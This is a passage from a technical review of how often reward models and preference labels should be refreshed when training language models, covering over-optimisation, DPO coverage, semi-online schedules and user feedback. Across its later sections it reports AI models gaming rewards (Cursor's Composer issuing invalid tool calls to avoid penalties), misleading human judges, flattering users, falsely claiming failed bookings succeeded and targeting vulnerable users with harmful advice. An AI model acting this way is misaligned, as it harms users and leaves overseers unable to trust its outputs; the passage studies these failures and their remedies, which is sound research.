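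Gao, Chen and colleagues blame an imbalance in the labels. Nearly all of a policy's solutions to an easy problem are right, and nearly all of its solutions to a hard one are wrong. Only about 8% of the Llama model's solutions were correct during training. A reward model can fit such labels fairly well by learning which problems are hard, without learning to tell a good solution from a bad one.

They corrected the imbalance in two ways. The first gave each correct solution a weight of $1 - \mu$ and each incorrect one a weight of $\mu$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of solutions to that problem that were correct. If one solution out of ten is correct, it gets a weight of 0.9 and the other nine get 0.1 each, so both groups have the same total influence. The second added the problem's average success rate, on a logarithmic scale, to the reward model's prediction during training, so the model had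 to learn only what made a solution better or worse than usual for that problem. Either correction prevented the collapse, and using both gave the best results.

The damage was milder with Qwen3-0.6B, which solved about 23% of its training problems. It averaged 15.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with simple updates and 16.7% with both corrections, compared with 14.5% for a standard method that used only the automatic checks. The collapse with Llama is therefore evidence against one way of updating a reward model, not against online schedules in general.

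Human choices between two answers avoid the simplest form of this problem, because every label has one winner and one loser, and a reward model can't predict the winner from the prompt alone. This may be one reason the online reward model of Asghari and colleagues didn't need such corrections. But as a policy improves, more of its pairs contain two good answers. If 95% of answers are good, fewer than 10% of random pairs contain one good and one bad answer. The labels for the other pairs mostly reflect small differences or chance, and a reward model trained only on those labels may gradually lose the ability to recognise bad answers. Keeping old labels, as Wolf and colleagues did in their pooled rounds, is a simple way to protect against this.

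Updates worked well in an experiment based on written human feedback. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge pairs of answers by writing a critique and then naming the better answer. They rewarded correct choices, with a bonus for critiques that made the same main points as a human critique of the same answers. Only part of the data had human critiques, so they trained a separate reward model to predict the bonus for the rest.

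This reward model remained accurate when the researchers updated it at every training step, but when they froze it, its accuracy started at a similar level and gradually fell as the judge's critiques changed. Judges trained with the updated model also did better on several benchmarks than those trained with the frozen one, and about as well as judges trained with human critiques for all the data. The full method, including the comparison with human critiques, made each training step 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one.

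The model being trained was a judge rather than an assistant, so the result may not carry over to ordinary preference fine-tuning. People also wrote their critiques before training, and at each step another language model checked the judge's new critiques against the human ones. Wang and colleagues could therefore update the reward model as often as they liked without collecting more human feedback.

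## Does the schedule matter when there is no separate reward model?

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference labels. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023. DPO has no separate reward model to update, so the schedule is how often the current policy generates new pairs of answers for a judge to label.

### The reward inside the policy

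The exact solution given earlier turns a reward into a policy. DPO uses it in the other direction, to read a reward from a policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the factor that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one label:

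$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The term $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is an implicit reward. It is high for answers that training has made more likely and low for answers it has made less likely.

Any error in this reward is also a change in the policy. For example, if people mistakenly prefer the longer of two answers, DPO has to raise the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's to predict their choices. The increase has to be larger when $\beta$ is small.

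### Over-optimisation in a single pass

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO over-optimises. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two similar methods with different loss functions, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

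As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the formula. The same shape appeared with a different model, Gemma2-2b, and a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

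When the penalty was weak, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after about a quarter of the data, or 23,000 labels, and then got worse. Every label was new to the policy, so repetition can't explain the decline. The other 69,000 labels added information about people's preferences, but they concerned summaries written before training. This is good evidence that extra labels on old answers don't prevent over-optimisation, although a stronger penalty or early stopping might have made those labels more useful.

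The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to it, especially with IPO. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. The implicit reward's accuracy on labelled pairs also had almost no relation to the win rate of policies trained with DPO or SLiC, so a developer could not have used that accuracy to tell when the win rate peaked.

People labelled the training data but GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could reflect differences between GPT-4's preferences and the labellers'. The gold-reward simulation had no such differences because it used the same judge for labelling and evaluation.

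### Answers that nobody compared

DPO learns only how the answers in each labelled pair compare. Suppose the starting policy gives answers A and B half the time each and almost never gives C. A and B are equally good, and people have compared only those two. Any policy that gives A and B equally often predicts people's choices as well as the starting policy does, even if it gives C 40% of the time or almost every time. Rafailov and colleagues use a similar example to show that the DPO loss can have infinitely many solutions, some of which favour answers outside the data.

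Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this problem in terms of coverage, meaning how well the starting policy's answers represent those of other policies. Global coverage requires that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

No policy can then make any answer more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as likely as it was at the start. Since some policy always gives answer C, the starting policy must give it with probability at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Partial coverage sets a similar limit, $C_{\varepsilon}$, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $\varepsilon$.

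Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, even if its implicit reward is nearly correct for answers A and B. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an implicit reward that is 0.05 too low for both answers reduces their combined probability to about 61%, and the remaining 39% goes to C. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then infinite if that policy never gives C, and about 17 nats if it gives C with a probability of $10^{-20}$. Comparisons between A and B can't reveal the error, because it is the same for both.

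Reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model needs only partial coverage. It calculates the KL penalty on the answers the policy gives, so giving C increases the penalty. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the divergence can't exceed $2R/\beta$. DPO derives from the same penalised objective, but its loss uses the probabilities of labelled answers only. The guarantee for reinforcement learning can still be weak, because $C_{\varepsilon}$ may be very large even when the KL divergence is moderate.

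This advantage requires new answers but no new human labels. Song and colleagues tested HyPO, which trains with DPO on the existing labels and adds a KL penalty on unlabelled answers from the current policy. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, and its divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats. Part of DPO's weakness therefore comes from training without answers from the current policy.

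However, a penalty discourages unfamiliar answers whether they are good or bad. Suppose people like concise answers but have compared only long ones with medium ones. If the policy generalises from length, it may correctly make short answers more likely even though nobody has judged one. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 answers that shared features, using labels that covered only 50 of the answers. DPO raised the probability of the best unlabelled answer. When they removed the shared features, DPO could raise the probability of bad unlabelled answers. Fresh labels are most valuable in this second case, because a judge can reject the bad answers once the policy begins to give them.

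### The same loss with old and new answers

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training using the same IPO loss. They took four public datasets of human choices, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, but used the original choices only to train an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model. They then used that model to relabel the data and later to evaluate the policies.

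Both versions learned from the same fixed labels, but only the online policy trained on its own answers, which a frozen proxy preference model ranked. The policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters, and the proxy labelled about 128,000 pairs over 4,000 training steps.

Both the online and offline versions over-optimised, but at the same KL divergence the online policies generally had higher win rates. They also reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. The researchers tried a range of settings for offline training but only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline version is unlikely to explain the difference.

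They first asked whether online training did better because it covered more kinds of answers. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run. Training on them in random order barely improved on ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling eventually made performance much worse. The answers therefore had to come from a fairly recent policy, but not necessarily the latest one.

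Improving the answers in the offline data wasn't enough either. Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which the final online policies wrote both answers in every pair and the gold model labelled them. Policies trained offline on these pairs were only slightly better than the starting policy. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting policy worked better, perhaps because they were closer to what the new policy would write at the start of training.

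Another possible explanation was that the proxy predicted preferences more accurately than the offline policy's implicit reward. The proxy was 70–90% accurate on its training data, while the implicit reward peaked at about 70%. But offline policies that predicted preferences better did not write better answers, so the researchers only partly accepted this explanation. The proxy also became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, which helps explain why online training over-optimised too.

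Changing the loss usually did not remove the gap. When the researchers trained policies only to imitate the winning answer in each pair, online training still did better on most datasets, but this time shuffled online data worked about as well. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap but did not close it. On two of three datasets, they also made the shuffled data almost as useful as online training. Coverage may therefore matter more, and the order of the data less, for large models than the first test suggested.

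With direct methods, then, recent answers seem to help even when they bring no new information about preferences.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Shangmin Guo and colleagues used a separate language model to judge answers instead of relying on preferences in the training data, because asking people at every training step would have been too expensive. At each step, the current policy writes two answers and the other model chooses between them, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes. The policy then trains on that choice with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss.

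An AI judge makes an online schedule practical, but its preferences may differ from people's. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) proposes asking the judge for numerical scores instead of choices between responses, and reports that the scores agreed more closely with human preferences. Making judgements more informative, in addition to more frequent, could therefore help.

### Refreshing the answers less often

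Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often DPO training switched to answers from the latest policy. In the intermediate schedules, which they call "semi-online", the policy trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself between switches.

Two experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one training it on mathematics and the other on chat. For mathematics, an automatic checker compared each final answer with the correct one, and training paired a right solution with a wrong one. For chat, a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model scored several answers, and training paired the best with the worst. No person labelled answers in either experiment.

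The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved and the scores on two chat benchmarks. Each chat entry lists the result from an older version of GPT-4, then the result from GPT-4o.

| Steps between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 / 32.0 | 21.3 / 27.8 |
| No refreshes (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 38.2 |
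| 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
| 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 / 61.1 | 59.4 / 43.0 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 78.7 / 58.5 | 60.7 / 49.8 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 / 62.8 | 60.1 / 50.4 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps kept about 90% of online training's advantage over offline training on NuminaMath and all of it on Math500. The remaining differences are within the margin of error. Because the judge checked answers against known solutions, this experiment shows the value of recent answers when the labels are nearly always right. It provides little evidence about over-optimising a mistaken prediction of human preferences.

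The chat experiment is closer to that problem. Refreshing every ten steps kept 93–97% of the online advantage on three of the four measures, but only 39% on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. Refreshing every five steps kept at least 82% on all four. The two judges' Arena-Hard scores differed widely after ten-step refreshes, so the 39% result may reflect GPT-4o's preferences as much as the schedule.

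Even the less frequent refreshes happened quite often. The chat runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, so refreshing every ten steps allowed up to about 150 refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues found 100-step intervals too unstable for chat with their settings. They used only 1,000 prompts, which the policy went through in about 32 steps, so with a 100-step interval it would have seen every prompt about three times between refreshes. They did not test whether a handful of rounds would be enough.

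*Humanline* (2025) found that an interval of 32 steps, or 1,024 prompts, worked best for instruction following, again with labels from a reward model. Each round continued from the latest policy and also made it the new reference policy for the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference policy in some of their runs. Updating the reference lets the policy move further from its original starting point, so comparisons of refresh intervals don't always hold the KL restraint constant.

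A semi-online schedule lets a developer generate and label many answers in parallel without stopping after every training step. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) adopted one for this reason when training a model to design proteins, and used automatic predictors of protein properties to judge the designs.

With human judges, the same approach would reduce waiting but not necessarily the number of labels. A full chat run in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment used roughly 47,000 pairs, about 31 per step. Refreshing every ten steps would let people judge about 310 pairs at a time, but they would still have to judge all 47,000.

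More frequent refreshes also did not make the frozen chat reward model more accurate. Answers grew longer during online and semi-online training, which the researchers attribute to the reward model's bias towards length. They limited the effect by adjusting for length when choosing which version of each policy to keep. Online training on chat alone raised the policy's AlpacaEval score from GPT-4o from 32.0 to 62.8, but reduced the share of Math500 problems it solved from 47.4% to 35.0%. The drop in mathematics need not be over-optimisation, since training on chat may simply have weakened that skill. A policy trained on both tasks together, with the automatic checker used for mathematics, solved 57.3% of the problems and scored 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

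## Can frequent feedback teach a model to exploit its judges?

Most of the language-model experiments so far could not measure the judgement gap, because the same judge supplied the labels and scored the results. Real judges may choose a confident answer over a correct one, or favour answers that agree with them. More labels help a reward model predict those mistakes too.

### More labels from the same biased judges

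Suppose a user states a false belief. The policy can agree, which is wrong, or give the correct answer, and judges choose the agreeable wrong answer 60% of the time. (These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement.)

With 100 labels, the share that favours the wrong answer has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100}$, or about 4.9 percentage points, so there is about a 2% chance that most labels favour the correct answer by luck. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.5 points and that chance is practically zero. Collecting more labels therefore makes the reward model more likely to rank the wrong answer higher.

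If a reward model fits these choices exactly, it scores the wrong answer $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, above the correct one. Training with $\beta = 1$ then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5, by the exact solution given earlier. The effect of later rounds depends on which policy the KL penalty refers to. The table starts from even odds and assumes judges keep the same 60% preference.

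| Rounds | Odds of the wrong answer, penalty refers to the original policy | Odds of the wrong answer, penalty refers to the latest policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 (60%) | 1.5 to 1 (60%) |
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 (60%) | 2.3 to 1 (69%) |
| 5 | 1.5 to 1 (60%) | 7.6 to 1 (88%) |
| 10 | 1.5 to 1 (60%) | 58 to 1 (98%) |

When the penalty is measured from the latest policy, it starts each round at zero, however far the policy has already moved. Five rounds with $\beta = 1$ then have the same effect as one round with $\beta = 0.2$. This weaker restraint causes the drift, since the extra labels only confirm the same preference. But frequent schedules often use a moving reference, as the online schedule of Asghari and colleagues did.

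Fresh labels can correct a reward model's mispredictions, but they can also make it better at predicting judges' mistakes that the old labels barely showed. Suppose the starting policy supports a wrong answer with invented statistics 1% of the time, and judges prefer such answers 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 random pairs, only about 20 would compare an answer that has invented statistics with one that doesn't. The standard error of the measured preference rate would be 11 points, too large to show that judges have a preference. If training raises the rate of invented statistics to 30%, another 1,000 pairs would include about 420 such comparisons, and the standard error would fall to 2.4 points.

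Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result, assuming unlimited labels and a reward model with unlimited flexibility. For a prompt that states a false belief, they consider every pair of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. They calculate the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, then average over the starting policy's answers. If the judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and this average is positive, the reward model scores agreement higher on average, and a little training against it makes the policy more sycophantic.

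Training can reduce sycophancy even when judges mildly prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, provided they reject the worst agreeing answers firmly enough. Suppose judges choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is absurd. The log-odds of choosing it are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and training would reduce sycophancy.

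The result also depends on the starting policy. If it agrees with the false belief 1% of the time, multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises that to just 1.5%. Ten rounds with a moving reference would raise it to 37%.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They added a user's wrong belief to each factual question, generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. Picking the top-scoring answer from larger samples made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, so preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. The experiment can't show whether the labellers favoured agreement (a judgement gap) or the reward models mispredicted the labellers (a prediction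 gap).

Hiring more judges helps only if their errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that judges who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and checking that they agree with one another won't remove it.

### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot.

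In the reading comprehension task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. For each task, they judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which model had produced them.

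For reading comprehension, the researchers trained against two reward models. One had learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
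|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't making less effort.

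The trained reading model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so judges had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it often failed the judge's first test.

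The reward stayed fixed throughout training, so the experiment didn't directly test feedback schedules. After the model was trained against general preferences, judges approved 70% of its wrong answers on the reading task. If the same judges had labelled a new round with the same three-minute limit, they would probably have approved most of the wrong answers.

Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind the results. They found that the reading model was given only the first few hundred tokens of each story, out of an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually couldn't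 work out the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. In roughly the original setup, the proxy reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, supplied the full stories and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the proxy reward. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance without falling. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not be the only reason that training made the original model slightly worse.

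The researchers reran only one of the three setups, had enough computing power for only one run at a time, and used no human judges. Wen told them that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other sources of information, and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction. In the programming task, they found milder truncation, which affected roughly a third of the problems, but they did not repeat the training.

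The human results hold despite the critique, since people with the passage in front of them did approve more wrong answers after training. But the experiment shows what happens when a policy is rewarded for persuasion and mostly can't answer accurately, so it is poor evidence of how often standard training has that effect.

### Users who reward bad advice

Unlike paid labellers, who usually compare answers to someone else's question, users judge answers to their own, and they may like an answer that harms them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model trains on users' approval.

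The study used other language models as simulated users to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the users talked to the latest policy and gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The policy was then trained directly on these ratings with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a relative of DPO that needs only single answers marked good or bad. This setup is close to the best case for removing a prediction gap, because the feedback always concerned the latest policy and there was no separate reward model.

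The researchers used four kinds of conversation. Users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, asked the model to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, asked for advice about trying something harmful, or raised political questions that revealed their own views. When all the users rewarded the behaviour the researchers were worried about, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions, and agreed with extreme political opinions.

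The researchers then made the harmful-habit conversations more realistic by having only vulnerable users reward bad advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still behaving well with everyone else. Good feedback from the other 98% didn't prevent this, because the policy could raise its reward with the vulnerable users without losing any with the rest. The descriptions initially portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible, but the result held with other descriptions too.

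Targeted harm is also hard to detect from averages. If a model harms every user in a group that makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 200 conversations would contain about four harmful ones. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to each round, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter caught less often.

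These results are limited because Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, partly for ethical reasons. They wrote the instructions that determined what these users would reward, and they acknowledge that the advice scenario, in which users enjoy the harmful action and then rate the conversation highly, is unrealistic. They found similar behaviour after training Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they expect paid labellers to be harder to exploit, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

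That protection disappears when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this produces more sycophantic reward models, because a judge who shares the false belief in the prompt will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and later withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

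The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the reactions probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no test of how much each change contributed.

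The update generally did well in evaluations on prepared datasets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and released the update.

The trial with users was very unlikely to expose the problem, because OpenAI's metrics for such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If users liked being flattered, more flattery would improve the results in both training and the trial. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but not whether the model's responses deserved it.

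OpenAI monitored early use and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, a form of delayed judgement. It later said that it would add tests for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

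OpenAI noticed and corrected this problem within days, but other harms had lasted longer. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. By March 2025, before the update, chief executive Sam Altman was receiving emails from users who felt better understood than ever before. In some of these users' conversations, the chatbot was validating delusions. Grateful users are unlikely to report this kind of problem, however often a company asks for feedback.

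The case is better evidence about the kind of feedback than about its frequency. The update was one of five major ones to GPT-4o in about a year, not part of a rapid retraining cycle.

### Retraining within hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, has gone much further towards continuous training on user signals. Shomil Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes a model that suggests code as a programmer types. In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

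By 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the team collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for serious regressions and releases it. In a trial with users, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

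Cursor disclosed two exploits. Composer edits files and runs commands by issuing requests in a set format, known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other exploit was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Questions are often useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking them, and the model edited much less often. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

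Jackson and colleagues accept that rapid training on live users increases the risk of exploits, but argue that it also makes them harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and complain when the model doesn't help, so an attempted exploit effectively becomes a bug report. They also argue that using data from the latest model makes training less likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They don't report a comparison with a slower schedule that would test either claim.

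Their argument works best for failures that users dislike and notice quickly. Users may never object to flattery. A programmer soon notices when an assistant stops editing, but she may not notice a security flaw for months, and a five-hour cycle can produce more than 30 versions of the model in a single week.

User signals have also misled training in other products, on slower schedules. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly on a reward model's predictions of when users would react with "Love". In a trial with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight on these predictions raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight raised it by 28%. The heavily weighted version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Love reactions increased most in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship,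 where the GPT-4o case suggests that approval needs the most careful interpretation.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot whose developers released eight versions after its public launch in July 2024. They compared versions using one reward model trained on users' conversations and another on internal ones. For the twelfth version, the first reward model predicted that people would prefer its answers more than 70% of the time, yet engagement fell in a live trial. The developers concluded that the model had overfitted to the users' conversations. They now treat a large difference between the two reward models' predictions, or an unusually high predicted win rate, as a warning.

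The live trial revealed a prediction gap because it measured engagement without relying on the reward model. It couldn't have revealed a judgement gap in the same way, since people may spend more time with a chatbot that isn't good for them.

### What quick correction requires

Frequent review can still limit the damage from biased judges. In the illustration with a moving reference, the share of wrong answers rises from 50% to 60% after one round and to 88% after five. If a developer checked 400 answers against the facts after the first round, the estimated share would have a standard error of 2.5 points. The developer could then detect the rise early, rather than find a much worse policy by checking only at the end.

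Detecting a rare exploit takes larger or better-targeted checks. If the starting policy agrees with a false belief 1% of the time, 400 answers would contain about four such errors before training and six after one round, a difference that could easily be chance. Frequent small checks may therefore all miss a growing problem. When only some users are vulnerable, Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data, because general tests may not include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

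The check also has to be independent of the bias in the labels. It can use known answers, judges with more time or expertise, or measures that training doesn't reward, such as Composer's rate of editing. A developer's quick inspection may not be enough, because, as Wen and colleagues note, the convincing answers that mislead labellers can also mislead developers.

Once someone has found an exploit, the labels or the reward must change. Having time to talk to labellers can matter more than getting labels quickly, as OpenAI learned when it noticed too late that its early summarisation labellers were favouring copied text. New instructions also conflict with the earlier advice to keep old labels. Suppose labellers chose the wrong answer 60% of the time in each of five equal rounds, and clearer instructions reduce that to 40% in a sixth. The wrong answer would still win about 57% of the pooled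 comparisons. It would take five rounds under the new instructions to reach an even split, unless the developer removes, relabels or gives less weight to the old comparisons.

A developer could instead correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that stops training from making a policy more sycophantic. In the 60% example, the penalty is 0.41 points, which cancels the judges' bias. Applying it requires a way to detect when an answer endorses a false belief, and a policy might learn to exploit that detector too. The researchers did not test their penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected among finished answers.

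### Frequency and the kind of feedback

None of these studies isolates the effect of frequency. Wen and colleagues used a fixed reward. Williams and colleagues collected new feedback every round, but their main experiments did not vary the amount of training between rounds. The "Love" experiment varied the weight on user feedback but not its timing. OpenAI and Cursor changed several parts of their systems and published no comparison with the same signals on a slower schedule.

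A modified gold-reward simulation could separate the two. One gold model, with a known bias, would supply the labels, and another would define the truth. Researchers could then compare feedback schedules under the matched conditions described earlier. If the starting policy's answers already reveal the bias clearly, the illustration gives no reason to expect frequent labels to increase exploitation. If the bias concerns answers that the starting policy rarely gives, such as wrong answers with convincing invented statistics, frequent labels could increase exploitation because the reward model would learn what persuades the judges.

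## Is it better to judge each step, the finished answer or the later outcome?

People can misjudge an answer because they rate it before they see its consequences. A developer can delay the rating until the consequences are known, or ask people to judge smaller steps that are easier to check. Either choice changes what people know when they give a rating, and therefore how a policy can earn a good rating for bad work.

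### One recommendation, three judgements

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The assistant can read the specifications, but the customer can't. The assistant looks up the televisions, rules out the unsuitable ones and recommends one of the rest. A member of staff could approve or reject each step, or the customer could rate the recommendation, either when she reads it or after a month with the television.

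| | Approval of each step | Rating on reading | Rating after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge knows | The specifications, if she checks them, but not how the purchase will turn out | Only what the assistant has told her | How this television performs, but not how the others would have |
| What the policy can gain by misleading | Approval for a bad step that looks sensible | A high rating for false or exaggerated claims | A high rating if it hides better options or influences how she measures success |
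| Tracing credit to an action | Easy, because each judgement concerns one step | Harder, because one rating covers every step | Hardest, because the rating also reflects her own choice, the product's reliability and luck |

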